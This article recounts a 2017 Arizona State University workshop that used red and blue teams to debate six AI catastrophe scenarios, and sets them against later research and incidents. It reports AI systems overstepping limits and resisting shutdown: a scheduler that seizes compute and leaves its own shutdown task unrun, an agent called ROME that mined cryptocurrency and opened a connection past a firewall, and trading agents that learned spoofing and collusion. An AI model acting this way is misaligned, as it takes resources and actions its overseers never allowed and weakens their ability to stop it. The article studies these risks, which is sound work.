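# The 2017 Arizona State University workshop on adverse AI outcomes

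## Who held the workshop and how the exercise was run

From 24 to 26 February 2017, about thirty AI researchers, security specialists and policy experts met in Tempe, Arizona, to discuss how artificial intelligence could go badly wrong and what to do about it. The Origins Project, a programme of workshops and public events at Arizona State University (ASU), hosted the meeting under the title "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes". The organisers chose six adverse outcomes for discussion: manipulation of financial markets, AI-made propaganda and impersonation, a war that starts from false signals and hurried automated responses, autonomous cyberweapons, a system that takes over computing resources as a side effect of its goal, and a slow loss of human control to AI advisers. For each one, a "red team" discussed how to make the outcome worse or harder to stop, and a "blue team" discussed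 how to prevent it, notice it early or limit the harm. The sessions were closed to the public.

Lawrence Krauss, Eric Horvitz and Jaan Tallinn organised the workshop, according to a short notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Krauss, a theoretical physicist, directed the Origins Project. Horvitz, a computer scientist, ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, Washington. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, co-founded Skype. *Will we control artificial intelligence or will it control us?* (2017), published by Arizona State University's news service, ASU Now, adds that Tallinn also co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute, two organisations concerned with dangers to humanity as a whole.

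### The Origins Project

The host, ASU's Origins Project, was a general science programme with no special history in AI safety. Krauss's curriculum vitae lists him as its director and as a professor at ASU from 2008. The programme's home page, *Welcome to The Origins Project*, gave its aim as exploring "humankind's most fundamental questions about our origins", including those of the universe, life, consciousness, culture and technology. It ran academic workshops for invited scholars, as well as stage events at which Krauss talked with guests such as the philosopher Peter Singer and the actor Johnny Depp. About 7,000 people came to ten public events in 2015–16, according to the *Origins Project Newsletter* (2016). The newsletter also announced the following year's theme, "Human Challenges in the Anthropocene", which included the possible dangers of AI alongside climate change and conflicts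 over water.

Horvitz had already collaborated with the Origins Project on a two-day workshop in March 2016, which the project held with the US National Institutes of Health, on how brains and machines process patterns. The agenda, ASU Origins Project's *The Origins and Future of Pattern Processing and Intelligence* (2016), is that of an ordinary academic conference, with 29 talks in six sessions, on subjects from schizophrenia to robotics, and half an hour of open discussion at the end. Horvitz spoke on computational models of rationality, and Subbarao Kambhampati, an ASU computer scientist, spoke on the human side of working with robots. They were the only two of the 29 speakers who returned as participants in the 2017 workshop, which had almost no lectures.

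The Origins Project, the organisation best placed to publish material from the AI workshop, was gone within nineteen months of it. In July 2018 ASU concluded that Krauss had violated its sexual misconduct policy. That September the university moved the project into its Interplanetary Initiative, a programme about humanity's future in space, and dropped the name, according to *ASU's Origins Project to move under Interplanetary Initiative* (2018) in the student newspaper, The State Press. Michael Crow, the university's president, told the newspaper that the project had been Krauss's personal one.

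### Why the organisers wanted it, and who paid

Most of what outsiders know about the organisers' motives comes from a Bloomberg article of 2 March 2017. It is still available under its original headline in New Equipment Digest, *AI Scientists Gather to Plot Doomsday Scenarios (and Solutions)* (2017), and the South African news site TechCentral also ran it. Krauss told Bloomberg that planning had started about two years earlier, which would be early 2015, and that some of the project's backers had seemed to find Horvitz's outlook too positive. Bloomberg called these backers "more dystopian-minded" but did not name them.

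Horvitz argued that AI would not earn broad public confidence unless people aired and addressed every concern about it, and that getting the most out of the technology meant working through the possible bad outcomes "in more detail than we have before". Neither reason depends on how likely the bad outcomes are. Someone who thinks a catastrophe improbable and someone who expects one can both want to know what it would look like and where it could be stopped. The organisers, who disagreed about the odds, probably needed such a reason. The emphasis on detail also set the workshop apart from the Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AI conference, held at Asilomar in California a few weeks earlier, which had led to 23 general principles for AI development.

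Bloomberg named Tallinn and Elon Musk as funders, without giving amounts. Tallinn also helped to organise the workshop and sat on two of its red teams. Musk did not attend, but the organisers credited him with a contribution to the scenario about war. The choice of topics gives only limited support to the natural suspicion that the funders' own fears set the agenda. One of the six outcomes is the runaway system familiar from writing on existential risk, but four of the others concern people who misuse AI or fight with it.

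### The participants

Staff revised the participant list on the workshop's opening day. The revised list, ASU Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Scientific Workshop* (2017), includes 29 participants, whose affiliations fall roughly into five groups.

| Type of institution | Participants | Affiliations |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 12 | Five people from ASU; one each from Brown, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Michigan, Pittsburgh, Tufts and California (Santa Barbara) |
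| Companies and AI laboratories | 6 | Four from Microsoft Research; one each from OpenAI and Ledger Labs |
| Institutes concerned with existential risk | 6 | Three from CSER in Cambridge; one each from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute |
| Government and military bodies | 3 | One each from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence |
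| Public-interest organisations | 2 | One each from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists |

John Launchbury ran one of the offices of DARPA, which funds research for the US military. Vinh Nguyen came from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Jeremy Gillula came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online and often opposes the practices of intelligence agencies. Dario Amodei attended from OpenAI. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, held posts at ASU and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rachel Bronson came from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which maintains the Doomsday Clock. Two of the organisers were also on the Bulletin's board of sponsors, Krauss as chair and Tallinn as a member.

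Judging by affiliation, the workshop lacked some relevant expertise. Nobody came from a bank, a stock exchange or a hospital, although one scenario was about trading and another used health care as its main example. Every institution on the list was North American or European, which seems a real limitation for a discussion of how rival powers might end up at war by accident. Some participants may still have known these fields well from earlier work.

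The list also names nine observers (seven from ASU, one from Intel and one from a private company, Zeps Industries) and three contributors who could not attend in person: Musk and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and David McAllester. Published accounts of the workshop's size differ. Bloomberg wrote of "some 40" people, close to the 38 participants and observers combined. The Future of Life Institute, whose Richard Mallah took part, put the number at "two to three dozen" in its *FLI February, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which fits the 29 participants alone. Most likely, Bloomberg counted everyone in the room and the institute counted only those who debated.

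### From homework to teams

Before the workshop, participants could each submit a worst-case scenario, which Bloomberg called "homework". The scenario had to be set five to 25 years ahead (2022 to 2042, counting from the workshop) and use technology that already existed or looked possible. A scenario that has not happened by the end of 2026 may therefore still have most of that period left.

The clearest record of what happened next is Krauss and Huggins's *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop* (2017), an email to participants dated 20 February, four days before the workshop started. Amelia Huggins, the Origins Project's executive director, sent it, and the three organisers signed it with their first names. The organisers had grouped the submissions and "other inputs", including their own reflections, into six areas, with one particular adverse outcome in each.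 They admitted that some of the descriptions were more specific than others.

The attached scenario packet, the ASU Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is twenty pages long and opens with a page of team assignments. Its topics range in length from one page on financial markets to five each on democracy and cybersecurity. Some are lists of worries, and others are stories with dates, including one on health care that runs to 2050. All end with questions for discussion.

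Each topic had a chair, who presented the scenario and led the session. Accounts differ on how people became chairs. Bloomberg reported that the entrants with the "winning" nightmares led the panels. *Wellman participates in AI doomsday prevention workshop*, a notice from the University of Michigan, which employed chair Michael Wellman, likewise presents the stock-market scenario as his own entry, one of several that the organisers selected. However, the organisers told participants that they had assigned the chairs according to "our sense for interests and backgrounds".

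The credits in the packet partly reconcile these versions. Five of the six chairs are named as contributors to the topic they chaired. The exception is Bart Selman of Cornell, who chaired the session on war, for which the credits name Horvitz, Musk, Russell and unspecified "others". But a single winning entry is hard to identify. The cybersecurity topic alone has six named contributors, and all three absent contributors are credited on at least one topic. CSER also thanked the Future of Humanity Institute and the wider AI safety community for help with the scenarios it had sent in, so some of the ideas came from people not on the list.

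The organisers then divided everyone into teams of four or five, with two teams to a topic. They meant each person to work on two topics, and the assignments came close to this. If a chair counts as one place, 26 of the 29 participants had two places, Wilczek had three, and Bronson and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft Research had one each. Six people were on a red team for one topic and a blue team for another. Horvitz, the supposed optimist, was on a red team both times, and Krauss was on a blue team both times. Amodei and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute opposed each other twice, in the sessions on runaway systems and on the loss of human agency, with Soares on the red team. The organisers assigned these roles, so being on a red team is poor evidence of what a participant believed.

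### What the teams had to do

The red team's task was to prepare ideas for "increasing the cost, duration, or inability to address the outcome", including mechanisms or arguments that would make a successful intervention less likely. The organisers gave the blue team the opposite task, asking "What might be done to address and disrupt the adverse outcome from occurring". They wanted proposals for technical designs, best practices, policies, regulation and treaties. They also asked the blue team what evidence might emerge along the way and give enough warning for someone to act.

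To prepare, chairs were to send their presentations to their teams by Thursday evening, and the six topic groups were to meet one after another for 30 minutes each from late morning on Friday. Meeting in sequence made sense because nearly everyone belonged to two groups. Anyone who wanted more time could meet again after dinner. The main sessions filled Saturday and Sunday morning, apart from Saturday evening, when the three organisers were due on stage for a separate public debate.

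Each topic followed the same timetable:

1. The chair presented the scenario for 10 minutes.
2. The blue team commented for 15 minutes.
3. The red team commented for 15 minutes.
4. All participants joined an open discussion for 45 minutes.

That makes 85 minutes per topic, or eight and a half hours for all six. Open discussion took a little more than half of that time. In the prepared part, four or five people shared 15 minutes, which gave them three or four minutes each.

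The blue team's panel came first, so it presented its defences before hearing the red team's case. This order is a little surprising, since one might expect the attackers to go first and the defenders to answer them. The red team could then criticise the defences, and the blue team could not reply until the open discussion. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses in a proposed defence, but it also gave the red team something of an advantage, and a session could easily leave people with the impression that the defence had failed.

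### A debate and its limits

The exercise was a structured debate, which the organisers called an "experiment". The Future of Life Institute described teams for "chaos and order" debating each scenario in an exploratory way. That is closer to the plan than Bloomberg's description of the weekend as "a kind of AI doomsday games", which suggests a war game, where players make moves and an umpire decides the results. The organisers' instructions provide for no moves, umpire or score. The red teams also did not attack anything real, unlike red teams in computer security, which companies pay to break into their own networks.

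A malware specialist may immediately see a hole in an economist's safeguard, and an 85-minute debate that includes both is a quick way to find it. The debate can also produce a list of possible countermeasures and warning signs for others to study, and show which disagreements are about technology and which are about how institutions behave.

The exercise cannot show how probable a scenario is. Both teams assumed that the outcome might happen and worked on making it worse or better, so neither had the job of arguing that it was implausible. The exercise also cannot test a countermeasure. If a blue team proposes a monitoring system and nobody in the room can think of a way around it, the system may be sound, or the room may have lacked someone who could defeat it. People who describe what a commander or a trader would do under time pressure are not under that pressure themselves, which is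 a serious gap when the scenario is about machines speeding up decisions until they are too fast for humans.

Without an umpire, there was also nobody neutral to judge which side had the better argument. Launchbury told Bloomberg that the blue team had not fared well in the cybersecurity session. That may be a fair judgement, but Launchbury was assigned to the red team for that session.

### What the surviving records are

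The email, the packet and the participant list are planning documents. They give the intended speakers, times and tasks, but no record of what people said. No minutes, recordings or published proceedings of the closed sessions are known. Sessions may have run over, people may have changed teams, or one topic may have lost time to another.

Accounts written afterwards confirm several parts of the plan, but not the exact timings. CSER confirmed that its researchers Shahar Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired sessions. Bloomberg reported that Kathleen Fisher of Tufts led the cybersecurity session, as planned, and that each team had about four experts.

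All three documents became public with the files of the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, to whom Krauss had forwarded the email. Epstein is not among the participants, observers or contributors. Private websites host searchable copies made by text-recognition software from scanned pages. These contain errors (the packet's reference to Apple's assistant Siri comes out as "Sin"), so the document numbers are a safer way to identify the originals. In the US Justice Department's release, the ASU Origins Project packet is EFTA00287327 to EFTA00287346, the participant list is EFTA00287347 to EFTA00287348, and the email is EFTA00664234 to EFTA00664235. Another copy of the packet, from the House Oversight Committee, begins at HOUSE_OVERSIGHT_011284 and lists the same chairs and team assignments. The committee announced one large release of papers from Epstein's estate, about 20,000 pages,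 in *Oversight Committee Releases Additional Epstein Estate Documents* (2025).

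## Four scenarios of deliberate misuse and conflict

In four of the six scenarios, people use AI to deceive or attack one another, or rely on it in a conflict. The ASU Origins Project packet sets out a causal chain for each, but gives dates only for the elections and cyberattack scenarios. Bloomberg's report, which TechCentral reprinted, has only a few sentences on the teams' debate about cyberattack and one proposal about markets. No known account gives any team's argument about elections or war.

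### Market manipulation

That month, the Future of Life Institute quoted Michael Wellman, who chaired the session on markets, as calling finance "an especially vulnerable sector". According to the packet, it is vulnerable partly because trading is almost entirely electronic and runs over networks with well-defined interfaces. Data also arrives too fast for people to read, and a late response costs money, so firms have a strong reason to remove people from trading decisions. The profits can pay for a great deal of talent. These conditions help dishonest traders as much as honest ones. The packet predicts that AI will make existing kinds of manipulation larger and more effective, and at worst could subvert "the essential economic functions of global capital markets".

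One of those existing kinds is spoofing, in which a trader places orders without meaning to trade on them. A spoofer who wants to sell shares first posts large orders to buy. Other traders see what looks like strong demand, and the price rises. The spoofer then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. US law forbids this, but honest traders also cancel orders routinely, so the difference lies mostly in intention.

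The blue team suggested treating manipulators like malware and recognising them from a database of known attacks. Wellman told Bloomberg that this could be useful in finance. No reply from the red team is on record, but the packet already included the obvious objection that "adaptive capabilities may persistently evade known detection methods".

Later experiments, including one Wellman co-authored, mostly support the packet, with a qualification that favors the blue team. According to the survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Wang and Wellman (2020) found that spoofers can adapt to evade increasingly good detectors, but that their spoofing then becomes less effective, so a detector may reduce the damage even when it fails to catch a manipulator.

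*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the database idea itself. On a simulated exchange, the researchers wrote fixed rules for known patterns of manipulation and had a computer search for strategies that would profit from misleading the market without triggering the rules. They ran each of the 24 resulting strategies on 100 new market paths, and the rules flagged none of the 2,400 sessions. In one setting, the strategy found by the search earned about 81% as much as a cruder, hand-written one that the rules had caught every time.

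A detector that had learned from examples did much better, flagging all 2,400. However, its examples came from the same family of strategies, so this is weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of attack. The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions of a large, legitimate market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell). When the researchers replayed some of the strategies on real Nasdaq price movements, the fixed rules caught them in roughly half to three quarters of the periods. A new search on the real prices reduced the alerts again, but in one setting it also reduced the gain by about 70%. A database of known methods would probably stop copied attacks and make new ones less profitable, which is useful but much less protection than antivirus users expect.

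The packet assumes a person who wants to deceive, but simulated traders have since learned to manipulate markets without anyone intending it. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a trading program that discovered spoofing by trial and error, with profit as its only goal. Another model learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making. Language models given honest tasks showed no such behavior in the *TradeGauntlet* simulations. Over 1,680 sessions, two Claude models set off alerts only by trading against their own orders, and one of them refused all 240 requests to design an evasive strategy.

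Collusion is even harder to match against a list of attacks. The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Dou and colleagues (2025) let learning programs trade on private information in a simulated market. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level by under-reacting to this information, although they had no agreement and did not communicate. In some markets the threat of punishment sustained the collusion. In others it came from a learning bias the programs shared, and this kind persisted even in efficient markets. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) adds that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising. Such cases are also difficult to handle under the law. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer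 Joseph Hall asks what could replace proof of a guilty state of mind if no person is behind a financial crime.

All of these results come from models or simulations, and AI agents still have a limited role in real markets. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Sarah Breeden (2026) said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In November, human traders still thought agentic traders were "a long way off", according to St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*.

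Regulators are preparing anyway, and they worry at least as much about accidents as about deceit. Breeden was concerned that many AI trading agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and make a crash worse, and she raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee took up the same problem in its November assessment (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). The US derivatives regulator added to the agenda of an October forum the question of whether its rules fit trades by autonomous agents (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). Some agencies have begun using AI to monitor traders' exposures and communications (Davis, *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, 2026).

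### Propaganda and impersonation

Shahar Avin of CSER chaired the session on elections and information. In the packet's sample story, machine learning fits each advert to its viewer and earns online companies a lot of money, while newspapers and Wikipedia struggle to pay for content. More and more information sources then make deals with brokers who customise the content too, in return for a share of the advertising revenue. Nobody can oversee the results, because there are billions of versions that change every hour. Some political and pharmaceutical messages seriously harm a minority of the people who see them. Another example in the packet is a Wikipedia article that quietly changes with the reader's country or party. The end point is "No consensus reality", where people share too few facts to act together on anything large.

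Impersonation is the other half of the scenario. The packet calls it inevitable that synthetic audio and video will become indistinguishable from real recordings in the coming decades. It predicts that by 2030 anyone will probably be able to produce a four-paragraph email that reads as if a close friend wrote it. Within about 15 years, such tools and automated hacking could together make the internet much easier to attack or, in an extreme case, useless for mass communication.

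Eric Horvitz, who was on the red team for this topic, gave some personal views as the workshop opened, in Science Friday's radio segment *Computer Hacks of the Future, and How to Prevent Them* (2017). A top concern of his was that AI would stealthily persuade people "to not vote or to vote differently". He also expected convincing fake videos of leaders "within a few years", which was a better forecast than the packet's "several decades". The email forecast also came true early. In 2026, a language model can imitate a friend's style from a handful of old messages, so a forger's main obstacle is obtaining them.

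It is less clear whether personalised persuasion works as well as the packet warned. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people took part in short online debates. Each person debated either another human or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the person, such as age and political leaning. When human and AI opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with those facts was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without them, it had no clear advantage over a human.

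A much larger study, by contrast, found that personalisation made little difference. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, but both methods also made the models less accurate. This study probably deserves more weight because of its size, and it suggests that the packet's concern about personalisation was misplaced. A campaign may not need a psychological profile of every voter if one well-trained model is persuasive to most of them.

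Chatbots can sway real voters, at least in experiments. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is a large shift for one conversation, but the participants had agreed to take part, and most people do not debate politics with a campaign's chatbot.

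Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used AI mainly to make political adverts. By one count, reported in Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), they and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups. Some used AI only to replace stock footage. Others were deepfakes, including an invented monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas, as Fortune reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). Fortune also cited the Wesleyan Media Project, which had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. The figures confirm the forecast about synthetic media, but they do not measure how many votes changed. Adverts that everybody can see and rebut are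 also a milder problem than the invisible, individual versions described in the packet.

### War by false signal

The war scenario, from the session that Bart Selman of Cornell chaired, combines two trends. Militaries compete to assess a situation and respond faster than their rivals, which leaves people less time to check their machines' output. AI also makes false signals easier to produce. In the packet's worst case, a government receives signs of an enemy attack, has very little time to respond and starts a large war. The signs may be an honest error or a forgery, such as a fake statement by a leader, that a third party has planted to make two others fight. According to the packet, a crisis also becomes less stable if one side believes it can fool the other's sensors or weapons.

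Honest errors of this kind happened before AI. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. In the scenario, a person like Petrov would not have time to doubt the machine.

The packet discusses Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, as a safeguard. The directive requires such weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The packet describes this as requiring meaningful human control, and Horvitz described it similarly on *Science Friday*. The actual wording is looser, since it does not require a person to approve each shot and the appropriate level can differ from weapon to weapon. A defensive system that people switch on and then only supervise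 can therefore comply. The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 with more detail on AI and on the review of new weapons, and kept the phrase about human judgment.

Three participants discussed the underlying problem in the same broadcast. Horvitz doubted that meaningful control could survive where "the first to strike wins", and said that designers had no good models of how AI systems on two opposing sides would interact. Subbarao Kambhampati of ASU concluded that AI systems would have to monitor other AI systems. Kathleen Fisher of Tufts, who was on the blue team for war, thought this was probably essential, since people are too slow for some decisions and stop paying attention during others. But she pointed out that a monitoring system is limited by what its designers anticipated. I think this is the hardest part of the scenario to answer, because an enemy will design a planted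 signal to be something they didn't anticipate.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. This is weak evidence about a real crisis, because no real country was at stake, but it does count against relying on such models to restrain hasty commanders.

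In the most prominent dispute of 2026 over military AI, Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's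 speech.

In the packet's scenario, competition between enemies pushes out human oversight. This dispute was about who within one country may set the limits, which the packet does not cover. It still matters for the scenario because the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, its own policy, whereas a supplier's conditions would have bound it from outside.

### Autonomous cyberweapons

Fisher chaired the session on cyberattack. In the packet's scenario, a state builds a program to operate inside an enemy's isolated network. Its handlers can rarely contact it there, so it has to decide for itself what to disrupt and when. It is also designed to survive and stay hidden, which makes it very hard to stop if it misjudges the situation or spreads. Criminals eventually obtain the technology, and a mistake could take down a stock exchange or a flight control centre. Bloomberg compared the idea to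 Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and then escaped onto other computers. The packet predicted the first such weapons in less than 15 years, or before 2032. It recommended kill switches or limited lifetimes, but said that restraining the weapon while keeping it useful would probably be very hard.

The packet's main evidence was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a DARPA contest held in Las Vegas in August 2016. Yan Shoshitaishvili, an ASU computer scientist who was on the blue team for this topic, explains in a talk abstract in CPS-VO's *AI Cybersecurity Workshop Keynotes* that the competing programs could find, exploit and repair software flaws without human help. The winning program then came last in a tournament against human teams. The packet compared this result to the early days of computer chess and Go, when programs lost to people for a while and then quickly overtook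 them.

The blue team argued that an attack by advanced AI would need a lot of computing power and communication, which would make it easier to detect. The red team answered that attackers could easily hide both behind innocuous activity. The packet describes a weapon built to work with very little outside communication, which gives some support to John Launchbury's verdict that the defence did not fare well.

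An intrusion campaign in 2025 partly tested the blue team's argument. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic (2025) reported that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few important decisions. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. As the blue team had argued, the attackers depended on a great deal of computing, and because it was Anthropic's, the company could notice them and close their accounts. But defenders lose this advantage when attackers run a model on their own machines, and Breeden estimated that openly available models were only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones.

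People chose the targets in that campaign, so it still differed from the packet's scenario. The Hugging Face attack of 2026 was closer in one respect, because OpenAI's agents hacked a third party without human instruction, according to Hall's article. But nobody had sent them out as a weapon, and an agent that breaks into one organisation is not yet a program that survives and spreads by itself.

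Defenders have improved as well. DARPA held the final of a successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025. The competing systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, repaired 43 of them, and discovered 18 real flaws. Shoshitaishvili and an ASU colleague, Adam Doupé, have since launched a conference on cybersecurity research in which AI plays a key role, as ASU News' *When hackers are no longer human* (2026) reported.

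The difficulty has moved from finding software flaws to fixing them in time. Breeden cited the UK AI Security Institute, which saw a "step change" in what AI agents could do in cybersecurity, and the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies, who warned in June 2026 that "the timeline is not years, it is months". AI was finding many flaws in the software of banks and their suppliers, and attackers can study a published fix to work out the flaw it repairs. Organisations therefore have to install fixes quickly, but rushing is also risky. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread disruption with no attacker involved.

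## Two scenarios of AI systems going wrong without an attacker

The workshop's other two scenarios involve no attacker. In one, a program that assigns work to data centres takes over its own company's computers. In the other, doctors and patients rely more and more on an AI adviser until nobody controls the advice. No known record gives the teams' arguments in either session, so the ASU Origins Project packet is the main source for both.

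### Runaway resource use

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER chaired the session on runaway resource use. Jaan Tallinn and Nate Soares were on the red team, and Dario Amodei was on the blue team with Shahar Avin and Greg Cooper, who had both contributed to the scenario.

The packet starts from two ideas, for which it cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first, orthogonality, is that a system's goal can be unrelated to its ability. A very capable system could have a trivial or harmful goal, and making it more capable would not improve the goal. The second is that some intermediate steps, or instrumental goals, help with almost any final goal. A system that plays chess and one that designs drugs can both do more with extra computing power, and neither can do anything once switched off. A sufficiently advanced system may therefore acquire resources and resist shutdown whatever its final goal is.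 Neither idea implies that harmful goals are likely, and the second applies only to systems advanced enough to discover these steps.

One suggested safeguard is to limit the resources a system can reach, and the packet describes how this could fail. A team at a large technology company has to speed up the scheduling of tasks across many machines. It uses a ready-made reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. The program assigns tasks to machines based on the current load on each machine, the queue of tasks with their priorities, and records of how long earlier tasks took. The score it tries to reduce is the time that tasks take, weighted by priority. The scheduler's own learning also needs computing power, so it is one of the tasks being scheduled.

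The scheduler does well in a test, where the learning runs on a single cluster of dedicated machines, and the company starts using it everywhere. A few months later it begins to run out of memory. An engineer switches it from a fixed capacity to load balancing, which lets it spread to other machines. This is an ordinary repair, but the scheduler's decisions now affect how much computing power it gets, which affects its score. It starts more and more copies of its own learning task, all with very high priority. In the final step, labeled "stretch" in the packet, the engineers submit a task to shut the scheduler down, and the scheduler never assigns that task to a machine. They have to switch off every server by hand, including some in remote places.

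The packet does not explain exactly why extra copies would keep improving the score. They might produce better schedules, but that gain would run out, since every machine the scheduler takes is one fewer for the users. A lasting loop is easier to get if the scheduler's own tasks count towards the score. In an example with invented numbers, 100 user tasks have priority 1 and take 10 minutes each. The scheduler's tasks have priority 10 and take one minute each, but they slow the users' tasks down.

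| Scheduler's own tasks | Minutes per user task | Weighted average | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 6.0 | 1,200 |
| 90 | 20 | 2.9 | 2,900 |
| 990 | 100 | 2.0 | 19,900 |

In the second row, the total is 100 × 11 + 10 × 10 × 1 = 1,200. Dividing by the sum of the priorities, 200, gives an average of 6. If the company scores the scheduler on the average, the score improves at every step while users end up waiting ten times as long. If it uses the total, the score gets worse from the first step and the loop never starts. The packet leaves open which one the company uses. The choice of score could also explain the failed shutdown. If the average covers only finished tasks, a shutdown task that never runs doesn't worsen the score, so the scheduler could leave it waiting without any concept of its own survival.

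The loop also requires a scheduler that can create tasks and set their priority. In the packet's description, however, the scheduler is given the priorities and only assigns tasks to machines. Load balancing might let it start copies of itself, but someone would still have to let it rank them above the customers' work. The company would also have to set no separate cap on the scheduler's share and have no way to stop it except through the scheduler itself. These design choices are bad but believable, and they are easy to avoid.

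The packet's introduction to the story describes a failure that is harder to prevent, in which the engineers foresee the problem and set firm limits, but the system gets around them by gaining higher access rights, disguising its work as other tasks, manipulating users or taking physical control. This would require a far more capable system than the story's scheduler, which never has to break a limit because an engineer removes it. The story is a good warning about careless changes to a tested system, but it is weak evidence for the two general ideas at the start.

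A case from the training of ROME, an AI agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, is closer to the harder version. As the team recounts in *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several training runs, and they coincided with times when the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had probed the internal network and diverted graphics processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a type of connection from the company's cloud to an outside address that can let someone past the firewall. Nobody had prompted the agent to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

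ROME did something nobody had requested, as did the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Unlike the scheduler, ROME went outside the limits its developers had intended. The researchers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" may be too strong, because they do not explain how mining would have helped the agent with its tasks, and mining took computing power away from training. The agent could have picked up a useless habit while exploring, which would still be dangerous, but in a different way from seeking resources to achieve a goal. The Axios headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), also goes further than the researchers' account, which does not suggest that the agent moved itself off the company's servers.

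How the team found out is relevant to the packet's question about monitoring, because the first sign came from a firewall unrelated to the training, and the training curves had not shown the problem. The team later built tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of safe behaviour for the agent to learn from. That may make unsafe behaviour rarer, but an independent monitor remains useful for whatever the examples leave out.

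### Loss of human agency

Gireeja Ranade chaired the session on the loss of human agency and supplied its main example, a medical adviser named "AI-consult". It begins as a device that listens to consultations, checks the patient's records and the doctor's past successes and failures, and offers advice. Spoken advice, as if from a colleague, works better than text on a screen. Health insurers promote the device because it reduces claims while premiums stay high. When the savings begin to hurt traditional insurers and providers, they lobby against it and warn about human dignity and jobs, but the benefits are so clear that few people listen.

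By 2030 technology companies have pushed into the health business, and AI-consult can interpret body language and draw on people's genetic, financial, shopping and location data. Doctors have resisted giving it their own data, but court cases have shown that it could have prevented serious harm, including deaths, by analysing doctors' physical and mental state. New laws have therefore made access compulsory. Its treatment plans are far better than human doctors' plans. As it develops, even experts can no longer follow its decisions. Some patients die because of them, and each time the courts rule that the benefits to humanity far outweigh the risks to individuals. Some legal analyses even suggest that slowing the system's development out of concern about accountability could be a crime.

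By 2040 AI-consult is changing patients' beliefs and behaviour to reach its health goals, and it is unclear whether anyone designed it to do this. Some people object on ethical grounds, but obesity, stress and infant mortality have fallen so much that no serious challenge succeeds. By 2050 systems descended from it govern health care and ways of living in the US and much of the world, without transparent or direct human control. Most people live "longer, healthier and happier lives as a result".

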